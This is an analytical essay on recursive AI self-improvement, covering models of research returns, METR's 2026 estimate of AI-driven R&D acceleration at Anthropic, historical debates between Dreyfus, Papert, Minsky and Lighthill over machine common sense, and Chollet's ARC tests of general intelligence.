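A serious weakness of the equation is that intelligence has no known natural unit. Suppose a machine's ability, on some scale, goes up tenfold every year. On that scale *r* is 1. If we instead score the same machine by counting the zeros in that number, it gains one point a year and *r* is 0. An estimate of *r* therefore means something only if it comes with a definition of what is doubling.

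### Do improvements get harder to find?

The usual objection to runaway self-improvement is that researchers make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same pace only because the industry kept adding researchers.

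This sounds fatal to the idea of an explosion, but the size of the effect matters. Suppose that the percentage growth of a technology A depends on the research effort R, divided by a term for how hard the remaining ideas are:

growth rate of A = *k* · R / A^*b*

Ideas get harder to find more quickly when *b* is larger. If machines do the research, and their effort is proportional to A, then A can replace R. The amount added each year is the growth rate times A, or *k* · A^(2−*b*). This is the earlier equation with *r* = 2 − *b*, so growth runs away if *b* is less than 1.

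The chip figures give a rough value for *b*. Over about 40 years, density doubled around 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Steady growth requires R to grow in proportion to A^*b*, so *b* is about 4/20, or 0.2, and *r* is about 1.8. Ideas got much harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a runaway if better chips had produced proportionally more researchers.

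Better chips don't do that by themselves. The calculation also attributes progress entirely to researchers when it needed new factories and better equipment, and it assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Software may also behave differently from chips. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed estimates for AI software and thought the returns could plausibly be high enough for progress to speed up, but the data were limited.

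### Does research have to wait for computers?

O’Shei (2026), a software developer and teacher, argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team working several times faster can write code and find errors in hours instead of days, but still needs time on a computer cluster, electricity and clean data to test its ideas. This is Amdahl's law applied to AI research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, made the same point about faster coding, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

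How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that the amount of research labour goes up while the computing power for experiments stays the same:

| How labour and experiments combine | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Either can fully replace the other | 5.5 times as fast | 500 times as fast |
| Progress depends on the square root of each | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
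| Each is useless without more of the other | No faster | No faster |

(The rows assume that labour and experiments matter equally at the start.)

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. When they measured computing power directly, labour seemed able to replace it easily. When they accounted for the growing amount of computing power that experiments on the largest models require, both seemed necessary. The first result favours an intelligence explosion, and the second makes one much less likely. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to show which result is right.

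The best reply to O'Shei is that AI researchers can use extra thinking to get by with less computing, just as the biologist can design a quicker experiment. But these savings are also improvements that may get harder to find, so this reply is only as strong as the reply to the last objection.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet raised a more general objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind works only as part of a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the mind alone soon runs into limits set by everything else. Most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools built up by their civilisation. He pointed out that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself, and he saw no reason why a single machine should be able to. He also noted that people with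 very high IQs don't usually solve great problems.

Chollet also argued that recursive improvement need not cause an intelligence explosion. Science already improves itself, because each discovery gives scientists better tools for the next one. But it has needed exponentially more people and money to make what he considers roughly steady progress.

Chollet's point about surroundings is a good argument against a lone machine gaining enormous power just by thinking, but a weaker one against the machines people build. Language models learn from the written record of the civilisation he described, and they can use its software. Developers can also run thousands of copies that share their results, which is closer to a research community than to a single brain. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so models have more of what they need for it than they would for, say, biology.

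The argument from science depends on how progress is measured. Progress looks steady by Chollet's measure, but exponential over the same decades when measured by chip density. And if a civilisation as a whole can improve itself, past science doesn't show what would happen once machines supplied most of its researchers, because until recently the number of researchers could grow only as fast as people could train them.

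### How much AI research do the models do?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and "leading" work under human supervision is not the same as speeding up progress.

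Asking the staff how much the models help them doesn't solve the problem. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report on risk as weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own speed. A trial that METR published in 2025 supports the last concern. In it, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial shows how wrong people's estimates can be, but it isn't evidence that the models of 2026 slow anyone down.

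Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A private version, which METR read, left more room for doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

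The first detailed outside measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models.

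METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

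The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The index also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi noted that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

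METR was confident that the speed-up was not simply the result of Anthropic increasing its training computation faster. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. People still directed the work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, most of the gain came from models that assisted researchers, not from models that worked alone. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR had distrusted this kind of evidence in May.

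METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. This is the most direct reply so far to O'Shei's objection. But METR was not confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Readers can't check the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details would help others go faster.

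Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, the point at which AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent, but a forecast by the company that makes the models is weaker evidence than a measurement.

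Anthropic's commercial interests are another reason for caution. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future". He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that such warnings are good publicity and that outsiders can't verify the pauses. This criticism of the company's promises is fair, but it doesn't account for METR's figures.

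### Will the speed-up compound?

A runaway needs the pace of progress to keep increasing because the models keep getting better. A single doubling doesn't meet that condition, since if Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, its scores will rise along a steeper line.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, worked out what the first doubling implies. A model's ability depends on both software and computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double in speed. If the two had contributed equally before, it has to triple. Cotra then assumed that software progress depends about equally on labour and experiments, as in the middle row of the table above, so tripling its speed takes nine times the labour. Since ideas also get harder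 to find, she guessed that today's models multiply the work of Anthropic's researchers by about 10, close to the staff's own figure of 12. The match is encouraging, but both numbers are rough.

The same arithmetic shows how much more labour each further doubling would need, even if ideas got no harder to find:

| Overall pace, compared with before | Software pace needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
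| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

Cotra thinks a reasonable default is that better models will speed up researchers more and more, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her forecast looks demanding but not absurd given the table, where staff reported their own multiplier doubling within months. The forecast would be wrong if people were still needed for the steps that models do badly, or if experiments were harder to replace than she assumed.

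METR noted signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, as they would early in a compounding process. It also listed reasons why it might have overestimated the speed-up, including the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. Minsky's first step has the same difficulty, because models improve most easily at work where they can recognise an improvement. A year of data from one company shows that its models now help to speed up the development of their successors, but *r* could still be above or below 1.

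## Common sense and everyday skill

METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled covered well-specified tasks, where a model can usually check whether it has succeeded. Few everyday tasks are like this. Since the 1960s, critics have argued that success in narrow tasks such as chess and calculus does not extend to the other things people can do. They expect machines to fail at common sense, the everyday knowledge and judgement about objects, people and events that nearly every adult has.

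Minsky agreed with the critics about the programs of his time. In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, he said that by 1980 there were thousands of programs good at specialised problems, but none could do the kinds of things a typical five-year-old can do. He disagreed with the critics about the reason.

### Dreyfus's argument

The best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, where Minsky had his laboratory. In December 1965 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, published his long attack on AI research. A later paper, *AI prediction case study 2*, calls it "famously combative".

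Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, described the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties in most branches of AI. Translation was the clearest case. Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, and enthusiasts expected good automatic translation to follow. Ten years later, after the US government had spent about $16 million, Oettinger thought the outlook was "grim". Herbert Gelernter, who worked on geometry, predicted in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in October 1960 the program he wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

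Researchers still counted these programs as steps towards human intelligence. Dreyfus answered that by this standard the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards reaching the moon.

A run of disappointments doesn't prove that a problem is insoluble, and Dreyfus accepted that he had to show why the difficulties were more than temporary. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, added a longer argument about the body. Together, the two works argue as follows:

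1. A digital computer can use only information that comes in separate, unambiguous pieces, and it processes them by explicit rules.
2. Skilled people rely mostly on know-how, which they can't state as rules.
3. Know-how depends on a sense of what is relevant, and nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant.
4. This sense depends on having a body, with its own movements, needs and goals.
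5. Programs can therefore succeed at tasks that people can define completely, such as tic-tac-toe, but not at most everyday activities.

Dreyfus's main evidence for know-how came from chess. In one of Newell and Simon's studies, a player thinking aloud noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then began to work through possible moves. He can't have found the rook by consciously checking every possibility, because Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. He might have checked unconsciously, but Dreyfus asked why, if that method was fast and accurate, he then switched to a slow, conscious one instead of continuing until the best move came to him. Dreyfus concluded that people first "zero in" on a promising area by a different process, and only then count out the possibilities.

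Dreyfus thought that learning a skill shows the same thing. People who learn to drive or dance begin by following rules, slowly and awkwardly, but later the body takes over and they become much more flexible. He denied that they still follow the same rules unconsciously. He also described brain-injured patients who could recognise a triangle only by counting its sides and reasoning that a figure with three sides must be a triangle. They used a rule, as a computer does, and could not get along in the everyday world.

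Betting on horses illustrates the problem of relevance. A program could bet fairly well using each horse's age, jockey and past results, perhaps better than the average punter. But sometimes it matters that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. The program would never finish checking every fact that could matter, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Picking extra facts at random doesn't help, because the program would still need a list to pick from.

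Language poses the same difficulty. Dreyfus quoted an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that this pen is an enclosure where small children play, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving the computer an encyclopedia to supply this knowledge "utterly chimerical", since the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Dreyfus added that the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are also open, so a machine that has to settle the other words first reasons in a circle.

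Dreyfus argued that people recognise things through expectations about the whole situation, and that the body holds these expectations. As evidence, he described how someone who reaches for a glass of water but gets milk is disoriented by the first sip and tastes neither. Minsky's group at MIT had programmed a simple robot arm to pick up blocks, but Dreyfus doubted that this success would extend to harder movements. Reaching two points that are close together may take very different movements, as when people scratch an ear and then their back. People switch between such movements without thinking, whereas a program has to calculate a path each time, and the calculation gets harder with every extra joint. Dreyfus repeated a rumour that an elaborate arm Minsky had built by 1965 still had no program to move it.

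Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an intelligent artificial body out of parts sufficiently like human ones. He also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. But he dismissed this as impractical, because nobody knew the equations for the brain, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

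This concession separates the claim that people don't follow rules from the claim that no rules could produce the same behaviour. A ball doesn't solve equations when it falls, but a computer can still work out where it will land. Dreyfus gave good reasons to think that skilled people don't consult lists of rules. To prove that digital computers could never acquire the same skills, he also needed to show that every rule in the computer must be about horses, pens or whatever else the skill concerns.

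### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published an influential survey of AI by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. British support for AI research shrank after his report.

Lighthill blamed the disappointments partly on the combinatorial explosion, which gets worse as a program's store of knowledge grows. He thought programs did well mainly when their designers had built in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject.

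Children's blocks show how quickly this happens. Suppose that the blocks are all different, and that a program has to find the right way to arrange them in towers on a table. With three blocks there are 13 arrangements. All three can stand on the table (1 way), one can stand on another with the third beside them (6 ways), or they can form a single tower (6 ways). The number then grows like this:

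| Blocks | Possible arrangements | Time to check them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | less than a millionth of a second |
| 5 | 501 | less than a millionth of a second |
| 10 | about 59 million | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10^20 | about 10,000 years |

A program that tries every arrangement can therefore do well with ten blocks but is hopeless with 20. A child could suggest the much better method of putting all the blocks on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, or 40 moves for 20 blocks, and no search.

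A program with a good method can avoid the combinatorial explosion that stops blind search. Researchers had known this for years. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described chess as a search among exponentially growing possibilities, and they looked for rules of thumb to cut the number down. Lighthill's objection still has force, because in this example a person supplied the method. The method also works only for this kind of task, and it would fail on an arch, for instance, which needs someone to hold two blocks in place while the top one goes on. If people have to think of a new method for each new task, each success will apply only to a narrow kind of task.

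### Papert's reply and the chess match

Papert, Minsky's co-author on *Perceptrons*, had already answered Dreyfus in an angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that he objected to people praising bad arguments because they liked the conclusion, not to Dreyfus's opinion on whether machines would play chess or ping-pong.

Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he told the story of the ten-year-old's victory twice. Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his 1965 sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

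The sentence does read as a statement about the present, so his protest was fair on that point. But he had also written that significant progress on games like chess would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital one. Papert pointed out that this left him with two choices. If he accepted that Mac Hack was a significant development, his way of judging the limits had failed within two years. If he said it wasn't, because it couldn't beat the world champion, he was only denying that machines would be superhuman, which would leave plenty of room for AI to succeed. The match is weak evidence about common sense, though, because Mac Hack was a narrow system.

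Dreyfus had also complained that a program betting on horses would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person because it would have left out some decisive fact. Papert replied that any person who isn't superhumanly quick and well informed will sometimes do worse than some other person too. Dreyfus had compared the machine with an ideal that no human meets. Papert's reply is a strong answer to the claim that the machine must consider everything, but it doesn't explain how people manage to consider roughly the right things.

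Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the item, and repeat, which finds one name among a million in about 20 steps. So the size of Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia isn't a problem in itself. The hard part is knowing what to look up, because facts about toy boxes wouldn't be indexed under the word *pen*.

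Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess doesn't hold up well either. He thought programs could master checkers because they could explore every possibility up to 20 moves ahead. Papert took seven as a plausible average number of legal moves in a checkers position. That gives 7^20, or about 80 quadrillion, lines of play, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about two and a half years to choose one move. Checkers programs played well because they examined far fewer lines. People seem to play checkers by intuition too, yet Arthur Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut champion without imitating human thought.

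In hindsight, Papert's best point was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

Papert also rejected the evidence from conscious experience. People don't feel as if they are calculating when they play chess, but they don't feel their nerve cells firing either. Someone looking at a clear blue sky can't tell from what they see that the retina consists of separate cells. This weakens Dreyfus's argument from the chess player who noticed the rook, because the player can't tell us how he noticed it. Papert had answered an argument against common sense in machines, but neither he nor anyone else had built a machine that had it.

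### Calculus and children's blocks

Minsky answered in his 1982 essay, which didn't name Dreyfus but discussed the same puzzle of why the earliest AI programs "excelled at 'advanced' subjects, yet had no common sense". Slagle's calculus program, SAINT, got an A on an MIT exam, but it took researchers until around 1970 to build robots that could see and move well enough to stack children's blocks, take them down, rearrange them and put them in boxes.

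Minsky explained that SAINT had needed only about a hundred facts. Most were simple rules of algebra, and others helped it guess which of two problems was likely to be easier. Minsky thought this second kind of knowledge especially important, because without it such programs only search aimlessly.

For example, suppose a program has to integrate x·e^(x²). One standard method, integration by parts, turns the problem into integrating x³·e^(x²), which is harder. Another method, substituting *u* for x², leaves half the integral of e^*u*, which is a standard integral. A program that can tell that the second problem is simpler will choose substitution and finish in a few steps, while one that can't may keep making the problem harder.

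Minsky listed many kinds of knowledge that a child needs to build a little house out of blocks: shapes and colours, space and time, support and balance, stress and strain, speed, cost and keeping track. The child has to know that a roof needs support at both ends, that a tall tower falls if someone leans on it, that a block in the wall can't also be the chimney, and that four blocks aren't enough to build much of a house. These facts come in different forms, and the child has to combine them at the right moment.

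Minsky concluded that much expert thinking is simpler than a child's play. Experts use deep but narrow knowledge, which can be very hard to discover but simple to use afterwards. Galileo was clever enough to see the need for calculus but failed to invent it, and any good student can now learn it. In *Uncommon Sense*, a part of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky made the same point about a logic program of 1956. It also contained at most a hundred or so facts, and most of the facts in both programs were similar to one another.

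Minsky also suggested that people may learn from their mistakes by building up "censors", which recognise situations where an idea failed before and stop that idea from coming up again. Thousands of censors could work at once without the person noticing. If this is right, Dreyfus's chess player didn't need to examine hundreds of bad moves, because past failures had already ruled them out. Minsky had no experiment to support the idea, but it shows how a machine could avoid considering most possibilities without a list of everything irrelevant.

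Minsky treated all this as a research problem. He wanted programs that held many kinds of everyday knowledge in several forms, and that tried to diagnose their failures instead of just trying something else. He admitted that researchers in 1982 still knew little about how to do this.

The puzzle is usually called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built very large and efficient brain systems for these skills. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it slow and hard because they are bad at it, so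 a machine may need less computing to match them.

Dreyfus had noticed the same thing in 1972, finding "a certain irony" in the fact that computers had been most successful with the so-called higher functions, while skills that people share with animals, such as recognising patterns, had proved difficult. Minsky attributed the difficulty to the variety of knowledge involved, Moravec to the amount of computing required, and Dreyfus to computers' lack of a body. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Faster computers would help a great deal if Moravec was right, but if Minsky was right, someone had to work out how to represent everyday knowledge and give it to a machine.

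In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the largest attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Over the following decades his team added millions of facts and rules. Cyc found some practical uses, but it never came close to the general common sense of a child. Its failure to do so over four decades is evidence for Dreyfus's view that people can't write their know-how down as rules, though one project doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

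### Does the argument apply to networks that learn?

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds in 1965 and said what he expected digital computers to achieve in each. The results can now be set beside his expectations:

| Kind of activity | Some of his examples | What Dreyfus expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Mazes, word-by-word translation | Success | Programs could already do this |
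| Simple and fully defined | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Success | Researchers solved checkers in 2007 |
| Complex but fully defined | Chess, Go | Small successes only | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016 |
| Open-ended | Translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | No success | Neural networks now do much of this |

Dreyfus was wrong about chess because, as Papert had pointed out, a computer could make up for its lack of human intuition by searching far more positions than a person could. IBM's Deep Blue did this in 1997, searching around 200 million positions a second. The result fits Dreyfus's view that people play differently from computers, but not his belief that digital computers were near their limit.

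Go and the open-ended activities are a greater problem for his argument, because machines succeeded at them by learning. Nobody gave AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go without human games, any rules about which moves were promising. A position in Go can have about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means about four billion possibilities. In training, the program explored only about 1,600 lines of play before each move, because its network had learned which moves were worth exploring. This closely resembles "zeroing in" followed by counting out. It is also a partial answer to Lighthill, since people didn't supply this knowledge of Go.

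In 1965, Dreyfus approved of Claude Shannon's suggestion that tasks such as translation might need a new kind of computer, which would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose single parts would not do simple, easily described jobs. That describes a neural network fairly well, but today's networks run on digital computers. These computers follow rules for multiplying and adding weights, and none of these rules is about pens or boxes. Dreyfus was therefore mostly right about hand-written rules but wrong to conclude that digital computers could not get past them.

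The toy box in the pen shows how a program can cope with ambiguity. Suppose that "pen" means a writing tool nine times out of ten, so the odds are 9 to 1 against an enclosure. If people write about boxes inside enclosures 100 times as often as about boxes inside writing tools, the odds become 9 to 100, and the chance that it is an enclosure is about 92%. If "Little John" and "toy" each make an enclosure five times as likely again, the odds are 9 to 2,500 and the chance is more than 99%. (These figures are invented.)

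A language model doesn't do exactly this sum, but it similarly treats meaning as a matter of degree. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts the lists many times, using the surrounding words. All the words can start out vague and become clearer together, so the model avoids Dreyfus's circle because it never has to settle one word before the others. Current models have no trouble with Bar-Hillel's sentence, but researchers have quoted it since 1960, so it was very likely in their training data. Similar sentences about other objects are a better test, and models usually handle those too.

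Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an expert on the mathematics of decision-making, considered neural networks in their 1988 essay *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain*. They were more hopeful about networks than about hand-written rules, and thought networks might show that people can behave intelligently without having a theory of the world in their heads. But they also saw a new problem in how networks generalise. A network has to treat a new case like the learned cases of the same type, and the examples alone don't determine what counts as the same type.

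The same examples can fit more than one rule. Someone who sees 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8, because each number is double the last, or with 7, because the steps are 1, 2 and then 3. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus told a story about an army project to train a network to recognise tanks in a forest. The network did well on the first set of photographs but failed on new ones. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows instead of tanks. The story is probably a legend, but networks do make mistakes of this kind.

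The brothers suggested that a network might have to share the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do. It might also require human needs, desires and emotions, and a human-like body. If so, they wrote, neural networks "still have a very long way to go".

Language models get around part of this problem in a way the brothers didn't foresee. They don't have human bodies or needs, but they learn from trillions of words written by people who do, and those words contain a great deal of information about which things people consider similar or important. For example, a model can learn that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen without ever handling either one.

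This does not refute the whole argument. The models that could answer simple questions about apples and oranges almost perfectly did worse after thinking at length about irrelevant statements. They failed to ignore what doesn't matter, which Dreyfus had said was hard. Most adults would not be distracted like this. People also write down only part of what they know. They rarely describe how they shift their weight on a slippery floor or how hard they grip an egg, so a model that learns from text has little chance to pick this up. Robots can learn some of it through practice, although movement has proved harder for machines than conversation, as Moravec would have expected.

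Philosophers still disagree about whether what machines lack is essential. In 2023 Anthony Chemero, who works on embodied theories of the mind, argued that language models differ from human thinkers because they have no bodies and nothing matters to them. In a 2024 paper, Johannes Jaeger, John Vervaeke and colleagues argued that living things can tell what is relevant because they have to keep themselves alive, and that no algorithm can fully capture this ability. On this view, a model's sense of relevance comes from the people who wrote its training text.

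Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever took the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that advanced language models really understand, believe and intend things. They said that critics who point out that the models lack a body haven't shown that a mind needs one. They also compared the models to people, many of whom lack some capacity that a theory calls essential but are still considered able to think.

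An earlier dispute about a real person tested this kind of reply. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described Madeleine, a woman with cerebral palsy who was blind from birth and had never been able to use her hands, but had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Lenat cited her as evidence that common sense doesn't depend on having a normal body. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that other people could move around in the world. This is true, but it greatly weakens the claim about the body. If someone can acquire common sense mostly through language, without the skills of driving, dancing and reaching that Dreyfus relied on in 1972, then those skills can't be necessary for it, though feelings might be.

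## Measuring ability outside narrow tasks

Lenat and Dreyfus disagreed about what Madeleine's case proved, but neither doubted that she had common sense. Machines are harder to judge, partly because it isn't obvious whom they should match. In *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a November 2010 interview with the American television science series NOVA, Minsky said the founders of the field wanted to build something that could "do everything we do", but he pointed out that no single person does everything. He estimated that an expert has to know perhaps 20,000 fragments of knowledge or skill and can learn only a few a day, so the smartest person might become an expert in four or five fields.

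A machine could be compared with one ordinary person, who speaks a language, holds down a job and copes with most of what happens at home, or with everyone together, including all the surgeons, plumbers and mathematicians. General intelligence requires only matching the ordinary person. Surpassing people at nearly all mental tasks comes closer to surpassing everyone together, because the machine would have to beat the experts in most fields.

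The interviewer also asked whether a computer would ever laugh at the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Minsky replied that some graduate student would probably program one that laughed only at *Seinfeld*. Anyone who knows a test in advance can build a narrow system that passes it, so a good test of general ability has to include something the builder couldn't prepare for.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

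In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed a definition of intelligence that addresses this difficulty. He argued that a score on a task measures skill, and that developers can reach any level of skill with unlimited training data or unlimited priors, meaning knowledge that a system has before it starts on the task. Deep Blue's designers gave it a great deal of chess knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself. Neither could then learn checkers from a page of rules, which a child can do. A model can also score well by recalling stored answers if it has already seen the questions.

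Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula is long, but simplified it comes to this:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Difficulty here means how far the test cases differ from anything the system has met. Suppose two learners both reach 80% on a new card game of difficulty 1, and each began with 100 units of relevant knowledge. The first needed another 100 units of experience, and the second needed 9,900. The first gets 0.8/200 = 0.004 and the second 0.8/10,000 = 0.00008, so by this measure the first is 50 times as intelligent on this task.

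Nobody can work out the denominator for a language model that has read trillions of words, or for a person. The definition is also open to question. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, includes Chollet's remark that intelligence is a process and skill "the output of that process". One speaker doubts that this kind of efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one sign of intelligence.

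That seems about right, and it affects what would count in Minsky's favour. A machine that had learned nearly every existing human skill from large amounts of data would outperform people at nearly all of today's mental tasks, even if it learned each new one very slowly. It would satisfy much of his expectation but do badly on Chollet's measure, and it would fall behind whenever the work changed.

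### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet's way round the unmeasurable bottom line was a test that gives every solver the same few examples and relies only on knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple shapes. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and the non-profit ARC Prize now runs it under the name ARC-AGI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

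In one task from the original set, each example shows green lines on a black grid, followed by the same grid with some black squares turned yellow. The rule is that squares enclosed by green turn yellow, so the inside of a ring with a gap stays black. The solver then gets a new grid and has to colour every square correctly. Most people see the rule quickly without being told to look for rings. A program that guessed "colour the squares next to green" would get some of the yellow squares right but fail the task.

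The puzzles held out for years, but each new version has fallen faster than the one before:

| Test | Released | Early result | Best results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20%, by the winner of a 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24%, by the winner of the 2025 contest | 95.8% by a commercial model, 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 100% or 81.2%, depending on the testing set-up |

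The commercial scores on the first two versions come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released since September share the 98.5% on the first version. The contest is a useful check on these scores because entrants have to use open models without an internet connection. According to the winner's press release, carried in FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Yi-Chia Chen's system came first among 3,543 teams, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

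Chollet's complaint that skill can come from heavy training rather than general ability applies to his own test too. Developers can't see the hidden puzzles, but they know what the puzzles look like and can train models on thousands of similar ones. In 2025 Google's Gemini 3 named the colours correctly in its written reasoning, although the puzzle was given as numbers with no explanation of which number stood for which colour. Presumably its training data included the format. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, though a network that small can't store much knowledge about anything else.

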